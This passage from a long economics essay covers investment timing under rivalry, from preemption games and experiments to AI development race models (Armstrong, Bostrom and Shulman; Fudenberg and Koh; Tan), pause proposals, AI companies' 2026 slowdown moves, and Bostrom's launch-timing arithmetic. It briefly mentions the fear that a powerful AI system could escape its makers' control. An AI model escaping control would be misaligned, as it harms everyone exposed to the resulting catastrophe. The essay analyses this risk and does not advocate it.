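Novy-Marx (2009) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In that model, the smaller firm invests early whenever the larger one would otherwise try to take its growth, which makes the larger firm's attempt unprofitable. The firms' gains in equilibria of this type range from zero to those Grenadier calculated. Novy-Marx also describes a collusive equilibrium in which two firms share a monopolist's profits, but it requires each firm to observe and respond to the other's moves instantly.

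All of these answers depend on a firm having future investments with which to respond. Two firms that expand every few years have them, but two parties who want the same historic building do not, because the loser has nothing left to withhold once the winner has demolished it. For a single choice like this, the leader-and-follower example is a better guide, and Steg's price rules offer little reassurance.

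### Waiting for somebody else to try it

Early movers can also produce information that later movers use. If that information arrives only when somebody acts, each agent would like somebody else to act first.

Suppose a new kind of project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth 200 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Two firms could each try it in separate markets, without competing for customers. The first to invest has an expected gain of 120 − 100 = 20. The second sees the result and invests only after a success, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If one firm invested at once and the other decided as soon as it saw the result, their combined expected gain would be 80.

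The first firm to invest gets 20, and the second gets 40 more. This creates a war of attrition, in which each firm wants to stop waiting but would rather the other stopped first. With interest at 5 per cent, a year's delay costs a firm 1, which is 5 per cent of 20. The firm will accept this cost only if it has enough chance of going second and receiving the extra 40. The expected gain from waiting equals the cost when each firm invests at a hazard rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year.

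The two rates add up to 5 per cent, so on average it takes 20 years before either firm invests. Each firm's prospects at the start are worth 20, the same as it would get by going first immediately, so the delay cancels the whole benefit of learning from the other firm. Adding more firms lengthens the wait, because each one has more rivals that might go first. With ten firms, it takes an average of 36 years before anyone invests.

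Steg and Thijssen derived the same type of balance for two coffee shops that run the same franchise in one town. If either shop switched to a different franchise, both would earn more, but the one that switched would pay for refurbishment, so each prefers to let the other switch. If the new franchise becomes much more profitable than the old one, switching first becomes the better position, and the two shops race to switch. As demand changes, the same two shops can go from waiting too long to switching too soon. A shop that expects a race may also switch before it begins, earlier than it would if it had no rival.

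Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, modeled two firms that can benefit from going first or second. The leader enjoys a temporary monopoly. The follower sees whether the leader's technology earned a high or a low profit, and can copy it for less than the leader paid. In one numerical example, the firms race to go first when demand is in either of two separate ranges and are more reluctant to do so outside them, so a rise in demand can start or end a race.

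Firms can learn from each other's decisions before they see any results. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models players who each know only whether they themselves have an investment opportunity. Many opportunities are a sign of good conditions, so players become more optimistic when they see others invest, and each has a reason to wait and watch. Investment can stop altogether even when conditions are good, because everyone takes the lack of investment as a sign that they are bad.

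Rivals may also hold back because they fear starting a race. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms that could compete for one patent. For some parameter values, one firm moves early and the other follows. For others, both wait longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to set off the other's research program. An observer who saw only that both firms were idle could not tell whether they were waiting for news about the patent's value or avoiding a race.

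### Experiments, building sites and gas fields

The most direct test of preemption is a laboratory experiment by Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), reported in *Preemption Games*. They randomly matched 72 subjects into 600 groups of three and offered each group a project that could expire without warning and whose value moved at random but tended to rise. The first member to invest received the project's value minus a cost that only that person knew, and the other two received nothing.

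As the theory predicts, subjects in groups of three invested at lower values than subjects investing alone. Changing the project's growth and volatility significantly changed when lone subjects invested but had little effect on the groups. This is consistent with competitors watching each other instead of considering how much they could learn. The 2010 version reports that the investor with the lowest cost usually won, which fits the idea that a cost advantage leaves some room to wait.

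The lone subjects are a useful comparison because people often invest too early even without rivals, as the students studied by Oprea and colleagues did at first. A firm that invests early in a competitive market may be making the same mistake as well as responding to its rivals.

Evidence from real markets is less direct, because researchers cannot assign rivals at random. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition*, examined 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the volatility of returns reduced the chance of a developer starting to build by 13 per cent, about as much as a 9 per cent fall in real prices.

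They also found that the more potential competitors a site had nearby, the less its developer delayed in response to risks particular to the project. Theories of preemption predict this, and dislike of risk alone would not explain it, since a nearby competitor does not make a developer less cautious. However, competing sites tend to cluster in attractive neighborhoods, so the neighborhoods themselves could explain some of the difference.

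Earlier studies covered offshore petroleum leases, commercial property and copper mines. Novy-Marx (2003) reports that they generally found valuable options and long delays, but adds that researchers had concentrated on industries where the theory predicts large effects. We therefore can't infer from these results how common such delays are across the economy.

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) finds that wells drilled during Louisiana's shale boom were heavily concentrated just before lease deadlines. A lease there gives one firm the exclusive right to drill, which expires if the firm has not drilled a well by a fixed date. Firms that knew nobody could take their place used much of the time they had, as the rule for options with a known expiry date would suggest.

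Royalties, as well as the wish to learn more, could explain this pattern. The firms owed landowners a share of revenue, which makes drilling less profitable and so encourages delay. In the researchers' model, a deadline can increase the total value that the firm and the landowner share, because it counteracts the delay caused by the royalty. Their results show that an expiry date changes when firms act, but they do not isolate the value of information.

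### From profits to aims

These studies are good evidence that rivals can make people act sooner, and that people wait longer when their rights are secure. They are less informative about agents that are unsure of their aims. A developer learns about a building's value from sale prices, which rivals can also see. The trustee with the old building is trying to learn what a donor meant. If another town opens a clinic, the trustee may learn how many patients it attracts, but not whether the donor wanted a clinic.

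The trustee also cares what happens to the building even if someone else decides how to use it, whereas a firm that loses a contract usually doesn't care how well the winner performs it. Suppose a second trustee has the same instruction, evidence and power to act. If it acted today, it would also choose the clinic, which the first trustee values at 40 on average. Neither gains by moving first, so both can wait for the donor's letters.

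Now suppose the second trustee is certain the donor wanted an archive and will open one tomorrow. The first trustee values that outcome at only 10, because it thinks there is just a 40 per cent chance that an archive is right. It should therefore convert the building today and accept 40, instead of the 100 it would get by waiting if the second trustee did not act. It loses the whole option value of 60, even though both trustees are trying to carry out the same instruction.

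Doubt still makes this race less urgent than it would be for a trustee who was certain that the donor wanted a clinic. That trustee would value the clinic at 100 and the archive at minus 50, so acting first would be worth 150. The uncertain trustee values them at 40 and 10, so acting first is worth only 30. In the experiments and the building studies, each competitor knew it wanted the profit for itself, so an uncertain agent may have less reason to race than they did.

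A race over aims can be worse than a race for profit in one respect, because it can justify choosing something harmful. A firm with no other business to protect can decline to invest and lose nothing, so it will not knowingly build at a loss just to keep a rival out. But suppose a developer would put the old building to a use the trustee values at minus 50. If acting now is the only way to stop this, the trustee should accept any conversion worth more than minus 50, even one that does more harm than leaving the building empty.

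## Why do rivals keep racing when all would prefer to stop?

A firm that drops out of an ordinary race loses only the prize, but in some races it could still lose everything. If several laboratories are developing a dangerous technology and one has a bad enough accident, the disaster also reaches those that had stopped. In such a race, holding back protects a competitor only if its rivals hold back too, and whatever it hoped to learn by waiting is worth nothing if a rival's accident comes first.

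Most theorists who study such races have had artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, because some researchers fear that a powerful enough system would escape its makers' control.

### A race with a single decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

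A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and beating an equally safe rival is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

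s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, compensates by taking fewer precautions.

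In the model, each team chooses its precautions once, so no team can slow down after seeing a rival slow down. The model explains why rivals take too much risk, but we can't use it to tell whether they could stop together.

### How far two watchful rivals go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can observe each other. Both advance their technology at the same steady speed, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently wipe out both firms' profits. This risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

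If a firm's rival has already stopped, each small further step raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also risks losing all of them. The firm should keep going while the percentage gain from a step is larger than the probability of losing everything, and stop when the gain has fallen to that probability. The interest rate doesn't matter because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits.

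For example, suppose two firms share a market worth 1 a year, and each firm's profit is

(1 + own)/(2 + own + rival),

where "own" and "rival" are the two levels of technology. Both start at zero and advance by one unit a year, and the hazard is 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. The proportional gain from advancing is then

(1 + rival)/[(1 + own)(2 + own + rival)].

If the rival stays at zero, the gain falls to 1/(4 × 5) = 0.05 when the firm reaches 3. The firm therefore stops at 3, with 80 per cent of the market, after taking a 14 per cent risk of disaster.

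If the two firms are level, the gain is 1/[2(1 + own)]. When own is 3, the gain is still 12.5 per cent, because a firm with half the market has more left to win than a firm with 80 per cent. The gain falls to 5 per cent only when own reaches 9.

These two figures limit how far the race can go when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. It can't end before 3, because the last firm still advancing has at least as much to gain from another step as a sole developer would. If both were about to stop together before 9, each would do better by continuing a little after the other stopped. Neither gains by prolonging the race past 9, and either can end it there by stopping, because the other then has nothing to gain from continuing against a rival that stays at 9.

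The rivals stop somewhere between 3 and 9. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, both stop at 9, because a firm that stops first at any earlier point does worse than if both stop at 9. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in such cases both firms continue to the upper limit.

| What the firms do | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stop immediately | 0 | 10 and 10 |
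| One stops immediately, the other goes on to 3 | 14% | 3.8 and 13.6 |
| Both go on to 9 | 36% | 7.0 and 7.0 |

Two firms that reach 9 together each have half the market, as they did at the start, so they have run a 36 per cent chance of ruin for no gain. Each would rather both had stopped immediately, but if one firm stops first at the start, it gets 3.8 and its rival gets 13.6.

The danger restrains the firms less than one might expect. If the hazard doubles to 10 per cent a year, the upper limit falls from 9 to 4, but the chance of disaster before the firms reach it only falls from 36 to 33 per cent. Stronger rivalry raises the limits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, where the hazard grows as the technology advances, the firms stop at about 1.0 if a technical lead has no effect on market share. With a moderate effect, the upper limit rises to about 3.5 and the lower one to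 about 1.9.

These stopping points all suit the firms, which would lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Everyone else could lose much more, so even the sole developer's stopping point of 3 may be too far.

### When a rival may not notice

Past the upper limit, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. Stopping together is easy when each sees the other's decision immediately, but harder when a firm could stop without its rival noticing for months. During that time, the rival would keep advancing, the firm's own profits would shrink, and the danger would be as great as before.

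Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology that is too dangerous from the start. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent per period, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The hazard is 1, so a disaster comes after one period on average if nobody stops. For each unit of current profit:

- Stopping together is worth 10.
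- Racing until disaster strikes is worth 1.18.
- Stopping alone, with a rival that never finds out, is worth 0.74.

(These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that the interest rate must exceed the growth of profits while both firms race, but the high hazard keeps every value finite.)

A firm that stops first gives up a little for a chance at the payoff of 10 from a joint stop. This is worthwhile if the rival would notice within 15 periods on average. With an average delay of 15 periods, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before a disaster, but a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that this chance is enough. If detection is slower, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, so ruin is possible but not certain.

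Faster detection brings a different problem, because a firm that expects its rival to stop soon would rather stop second and gain ground until it learns that the rival has stopped. The two firms are then in a war of attrition, like the coffee shops that each wanted the other to change franchise first, but it is short if each firm quickly detects when the other stops. With the numbers above, a firm gains about 7.5 times the average detection delay by outlasting its rival, and loses 7.5 for each further period in which both race. It will therefore hold out only if it expects the rival to stop within roughly one average detection delay.

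Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that the firms overshoot the upper limit, and that the overshoot shrinks in proportion as the detection delay gets shorter. Their proof requires that a racing rival keeps doing the same kind of damage however advanced the technology becomes. In the market-share example that damage fades as both firms advance, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### How much trust a stop requires

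A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, no matter what the rival sees. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to the same illustration and find three zones of trust. If news of a stop takes an average of two periods to arrive, the zones are as follows.

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | What happens between two willing firms |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
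| 9% to 17% | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | They may stop at once, and the chance that they race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises |

In the lowest zone, two firms that would both gladly stop destroy each other because neither believes the other. In the middle zone, they can stop on an agreed date, but neither will stop first. In the highest zone, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the other firm seems likely to hold out. If each firm thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to be willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms never stop is at most 4.4 per cent.

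The thresholds are this low because racing is so bad in this illustration. Even crossing the highest one doesn't make anyone safe. If each firm really has an even chance of being unwilling to stop, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them is, and that firm will carry on until disaster even if the other stops.

Better monitoring can at first make rivals less likely to stop racing, though further improvement can make them more likely to. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a rival's actions takes three periods to arrive, both firms can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for confirmation would take too long. If it takes one period, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because the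 rival will respond quickly.

This helps explain Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, which tells them when cutting corners could win the race. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has stopped, which usually makes it easier for them to stop too.

### Can the danger be irrelevant?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any mental work people can do. In the model, rivals ignore the size of the possible catastrophe when they decide whether to deploy first. The paper extends the logic of preemption, in which rivals act first to secure private gains, to a loss that everyone shares.

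Suppose deploying an AGI costs 10 and the system is safe with probability 0.9. A safe system brings a prize, V, and an unsafe one costs each of two rivals 1,000. The expected loss from catastrophe is 100 for each of them, whoever deploys. If the second mover gets none of the prize, then

- the first to deploy expects 0.9V − 100 − 10,
- the other expects −100.

The −100 appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first beats coming second whenever V is above 11, but deploying is worth more than nothing only when V is above 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If each side would lose 2,000 in the catastrophe, the region stretches from 11 to 233, because a worse catastrophe raises the value of V needed to break even but not the value at which rivals deploy.

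Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, stop sooner when the hazard is higher. The difference arises because Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. Suppose V is 50. Deploying first is then worth −65, deploying second is worth −100, and each side gets 0 if neither deploys. A party that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too. If deploying now guarantees being first, a party should do so only if it thinks there is more than a 65 per cent chance that its rival would otherwise deploy. That threshold rises to 82.5 per cent if the catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, so the size of the danger does affect the decision.

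Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can last if the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result is sound for agents who are already sure whether a rival would carry on regardless, but the parties still need to find that out.

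Tan also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. Changing this assumption alone removes the suicide region only when the second mover's share reaches 48 per cent of the prize. With a quarter of the prize, the region still runs from 22 to 163. If both sides can also hold back, a smaller share greatly reduces the pressure to race. With V at 50, giving the second mover a quarter of the prize raises the suspicion needed to justify deploying from 65 to 86 per cent. With 40 per cent of the prize, coming second is slightly better than coming first, and neither side has a reason to hurry.

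Evidence about the second mover's share is indirect. The AI market has so far supported several companies at once. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, in competition with OpenAI and others. But Tan's claim is about a much more powerful technology, which a leader might use to shut rivals out even if several companies share the market today.

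Tan's model is most troubling when each side believes it is the more careful one, since at least one of them must be wrong. If a party thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 89, deploying first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 10, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. If it were sure the rival would otherwise deploy, it would then deploy first even for a worthless prize. The trustee who accepts a harmful conversion to keep out a worse developer reasons the same way.

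### Could everybody agree to wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very ambitious shared wait in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humanity should first make itself safe from destruction and then take as long as it needs to decide what future it wants, before doing anything irreversible. He called this period of deciding the long reflection. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), doubts that it will ever fully happen but treats it as an ideal that societies could approach.

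The long reflection resembles the trustee's year, but for a whole civilization. It has the same appeal, since the stakes are enormous and people still disagree about what matters, but it works only if nobody acts in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), that small everyday choices add up within decades to changes that would be far too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a powerful world government.

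Hanson's objection is hard to answer if the wait is meant to cover everything. It is weaker against a short pause in one technology, because ordinary life could go on changing. But even a narrow pause needs a way to make sure everybody joins, and much can go wrong in arranging that.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several could happen if the pause didn't stop everyone. Developers might move their work underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push AI from civilian into military hands. Some parties to an international agreement might cheat, or governments might clash over accusations of cheating.

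Stricter enforcement would deal with these problems but create others. A control system strong enough to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that people might keep putting off the launch, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water.

A pause in AI development would have its own dangers. The world would remain exposed to existing AI systems and to other risks that better AI might have reduced. A recession could make people more hostile to one another. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended.

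If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly written rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger.

Even an unsuccessful campaign could do harm. If no catastrophe followed, those who had warned of one would lose credibility. The campaign might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and so speed up the race. It could also radicalize some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and sideline their safety researchers.

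Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he notes that calls for a pause could also do some good, such as by attracting more money for safety research. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that pauses usually fail. No single design avoids every outcome on the list, because preventing one can make another more likely. A strict global agreement, for example, makes cheating less likely but a permanent ban more likely.

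Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company in the lead to use some of that lead to take extra precautions. This needs no treaty or inspectors, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. The leading company is in a similar position to the lower-cost firm in the previous section, which could wait until its rival was nearly ready to build. But Bostrom puts the leading AI company's advantage at only a few months, so the pause would be short.

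If the US and China were equally advanced in AI, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centers were idle. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the inspectors would shorten the detection delay, and the fixed period would reduce the loss from having trusted the wrong partner.

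### What AI companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These answers match Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm would stop if the other did, but they are weak evidence for it. The model was built to explain such remarks, and an executive risks little by saying he would stop if everybody else did.

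*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. It also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown, but doesn't call for an immediate pause. This is what one would expect from people who think a joint stop is desirable but can't yet be verified.

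The companies' leaders moved closer to this position in September. Amodei published an essay with a plan for slowing the development of advanced AI, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of the leading companies could slow down whenever it liked, but that their proposals relied on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. OpenAI did say that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, which is a more costly signal than a statement of support.

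The US government was less willing. Huamani and Chan list pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown, and say the White House doesn't want the country to lose its edge over China. Two companies that trusted each other completely might still be unable to slow down if their government saw itself in a race with another country. None of the models directly covers a race between companies inside a race between countries, because each has a single set of rivals, though Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to countries.

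Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model develops its basic abilities. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained the next generation of models, and UA.News reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

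A firm in Tan's suicide region would not delay for six weeks, since it would expect a rival to use the time to get ahead. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic didn't think it was in such a race, or at least didn't expect six weeks to decide the outcome. It most closely resembles Bostrom's company using up part of its lead. It differs from the stops that Fudenberg and Koh study because their firms stop for good, while Anthropic planned to resume and continued its smaller-scale research throughout. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up for part of the delay.

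It also gave rivals little to respond to, because outsiders can see that a company has released no new model but not how much research it is still doing. One of Amodei's proposals for federal law would address part of this problem by giving independent experts the same access inside a company as its employees, so that they could check whether it was following safety rules. These experts could also help detect sooner whether a company has really slowed down.

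Faster detection alone might not be enough, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can encourage firms with little trust in each other to wait for proof instead of stopping. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. A law would help with trust as well as detection, because a company would have less reason to fear that a rival would keep going if the government could make it stop. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. They were also proposing common rules, rather than a slowdown that Anthropic could observe and match.

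Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to stay at the forefront and adopt responsible practices that its competitors will copy. Amodei says that other companies take an interest in a practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that some practices spread this way, but argues that Anthropic's presence at the forefront also pushes others to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

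Tan's calculation supports this worry, since a company that believes it is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to get there first. Amodei's account supports the opposite view, but it comes from the company whose strategy is in question. How competitors respond when Anthropic slows down would be better evidence. If they use the time to catch up, each further delay will shrink Anthropic's lead, and Tan's assumption that rivals carry on regardless will look more realistic. If they visibly slow down too, companies will have a reason to trust one another to keep to a longer pause.

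## What is lost while an agent waits?

Something would be lost even if every company kept to a pause. Resources can run down while nobody uses them, and people can go on suffering a harm that an earlier choice would have ended. The trustee's formula included both losses but used invented figures. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out the losses for choices that affect everybody. Their conclusions about when to act range from launching a dangerous technology at once to waiting millions of years.

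Much of that spread comes from a disagreement about whose welfare counts. The person-affecting view includes only people who exist or will exist whatever the agent chooses. The impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on the choice.

### Stars burning for nobody

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying its spread beyond Earth. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses the energy. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support worthwhile lives, so on the impersonal view, every century of delay means losing the lives that a century of starlight could have supported.

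The calculation starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. A computer built around a star could perhaps perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. Computers around all the stars could run about 10³⁸ minds at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also considers ten billion ordinary humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

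Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom argues against hurrying, because a civilization that destroys itself on the way loses everything. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable period is one billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of it, which is the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore considers removing one percentage point of risk worth more than ten million years of delay. The number of possible lives does not affect this result, since both losses are shares of the same total. According to a reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay.

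An agent that waits loses access to galaxies as well as starlight. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) examines the limits that physics places on how much of the universe we can observe or affect. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. But space is expanding ever faster, so a ship travelling at the speed of light could reach some galaxies if it left today but not if it left next year.

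The limit of the reachable region now lies about 16.5 billion light years away, and setting out a year later brings it about one light year closer. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so each year the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which is three or four galaxies. At that rate, losing 1 per cent would take 55 million years, so Bostrom's ten million years is on the low side for this kind of loss.

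The result depends on a discount rate of almost exactly zero, although Bostrom writes that the argument can accommodate some discounting of future goods. An agent that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year loses 1 per cent of the total by waiting a year, so for that agent reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million.

The result also assumes that nothing else goes wrong during the wait. If wars, pandemics and other dangers bring a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting will cancel out the percentage point that the delay was supposed to save. On the impersonal view, then, the main drawback of delay is likely to be the danger of a disaster in the meantime, and the wasted stars hardly matter by comparison.

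### Resources that grow while an agent holds them

Unlike starlight, money can grow while its owner waits. In a podcast interview on "patient philanthropy" (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that donors should usually build up resources for later use, possibly for longer than a human lifetime. At 5 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two. Later trustees would also know more. A donor two hundred years ago could not have known that bed nets prevent malaria, because nobody had yet shown that mosquitoes spread the disease.

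Trammell uses land to illustrate how cheaply a patient agent can buy resources for the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as the land itself, so somebody who buys the land and sells the lease pays about a tenth of the full price to have the land after the first century.

A fund can grow in this way because other people use the money in the meantime, whereas nobody uses the light of a distant star. But both the fund and its purpose have to survive. Wiblin and colleagues mention the risks of war, revolution and financial collapse, and the chance that later trustees will run the fund for their own benefit. Loyal trustees could also be a problem if the founder was wrong. The original charter of the Rhodes Scholarships, for example, limited them to white Christian men.

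These dangers work like the hazard rate in the investment models. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists extinction, expropriation, changes in values and changes in the opportunities for giving as reasons to discount the future, even for a donor who cares equally about people born later. A small change in these hazards can decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year and the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2 per cent a year. If the yearly chance of losing the fund or its purpose is 2 per cent, the expected good from waiting a century is 2.4 times what the donor could do today, although there is only a 13 per cent chance that anything will be left. If the yearly chance is 3 per cent, the expected good is only 0.86 times what the donor could do today. Nobody can measure such a hazard over a century to within one percentage point, so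 the case for patience is much less certain than compound interest alone suggests.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that poor people could do the investing themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion now and they invested it in a share fund earning 7 per cent a year, their portfolios would be worth $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they would rather spend the money, that seems a good reason to let them. But this argument works only if the recipients care as much about their descendants as the donor does. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) considers a philanthropist whose rate of pure time preference differs from that of other funders. A donor who gives next century's poor the same weight as today's may well want to save more than today's poor would.

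### The deaths that continue

Delay is much worse on a person-affecting view, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity spread through space, extinction matters on this view because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each existing life. That makes it comparable to poverty and disease, and preventing it doesn't automatically take priority over reducing them. But if people alive today have even a small chance of living to share in that future, they have a strong reason to want advanced technology soon.

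Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quantifies the tradeoff between building superintelligence sooner and waiting, and lists ways a pause can backfire. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of those diseases and reverse aging, but one that did not might kill everybody. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

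The simplest version of his model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everybody would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when

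(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below 97 per cent.

The threshold for acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 per cent. This medical assumption matters just as much as the moral ones, which Bostrom's critics mostly attack. A superintelligence that cured cancer but did nothing about aging would not come close to justifying a 97 per cent risk.

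### How long to wait for a safer launch

An agent that can choose when to launch can do better by waiting, because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom cites a minimal model by Binder (2021) of the trade-off between the background risk of disaster and the one-off risk of launching. The rule behind such models can be derived in a few lines.

Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everybody, k the proportional rate at which research reduces p, and m the hazard of dying from something else first. If life after a successful launch would be very long, the years before it hardly count, and what matters is the chance of living to see a launch succeed. Waiting for a short time, dt, changes that chance in two ways:

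- Research makes the launch safer, which adds pk dt.
- A person dies before the launch with probability m dt, and so misses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. This takes away m(1 − p) dt.

Waiting is worthwhile while pk is larger than m(1 − p). The agent should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to

p = m/(m + k)

and then launch.

With a life expectancy of 40 years, m is 1/40, or 0.025. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and k is 0.2, the agent should launch when the risk falls to 0.025/0.225, or 11 per cent, which takes about 7.5 years. In that time 17 per cent of the people alive today will die, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50 to 74 per cent.

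The next table keeps the same death rate and starting risk and changes only the speed of safety progress.

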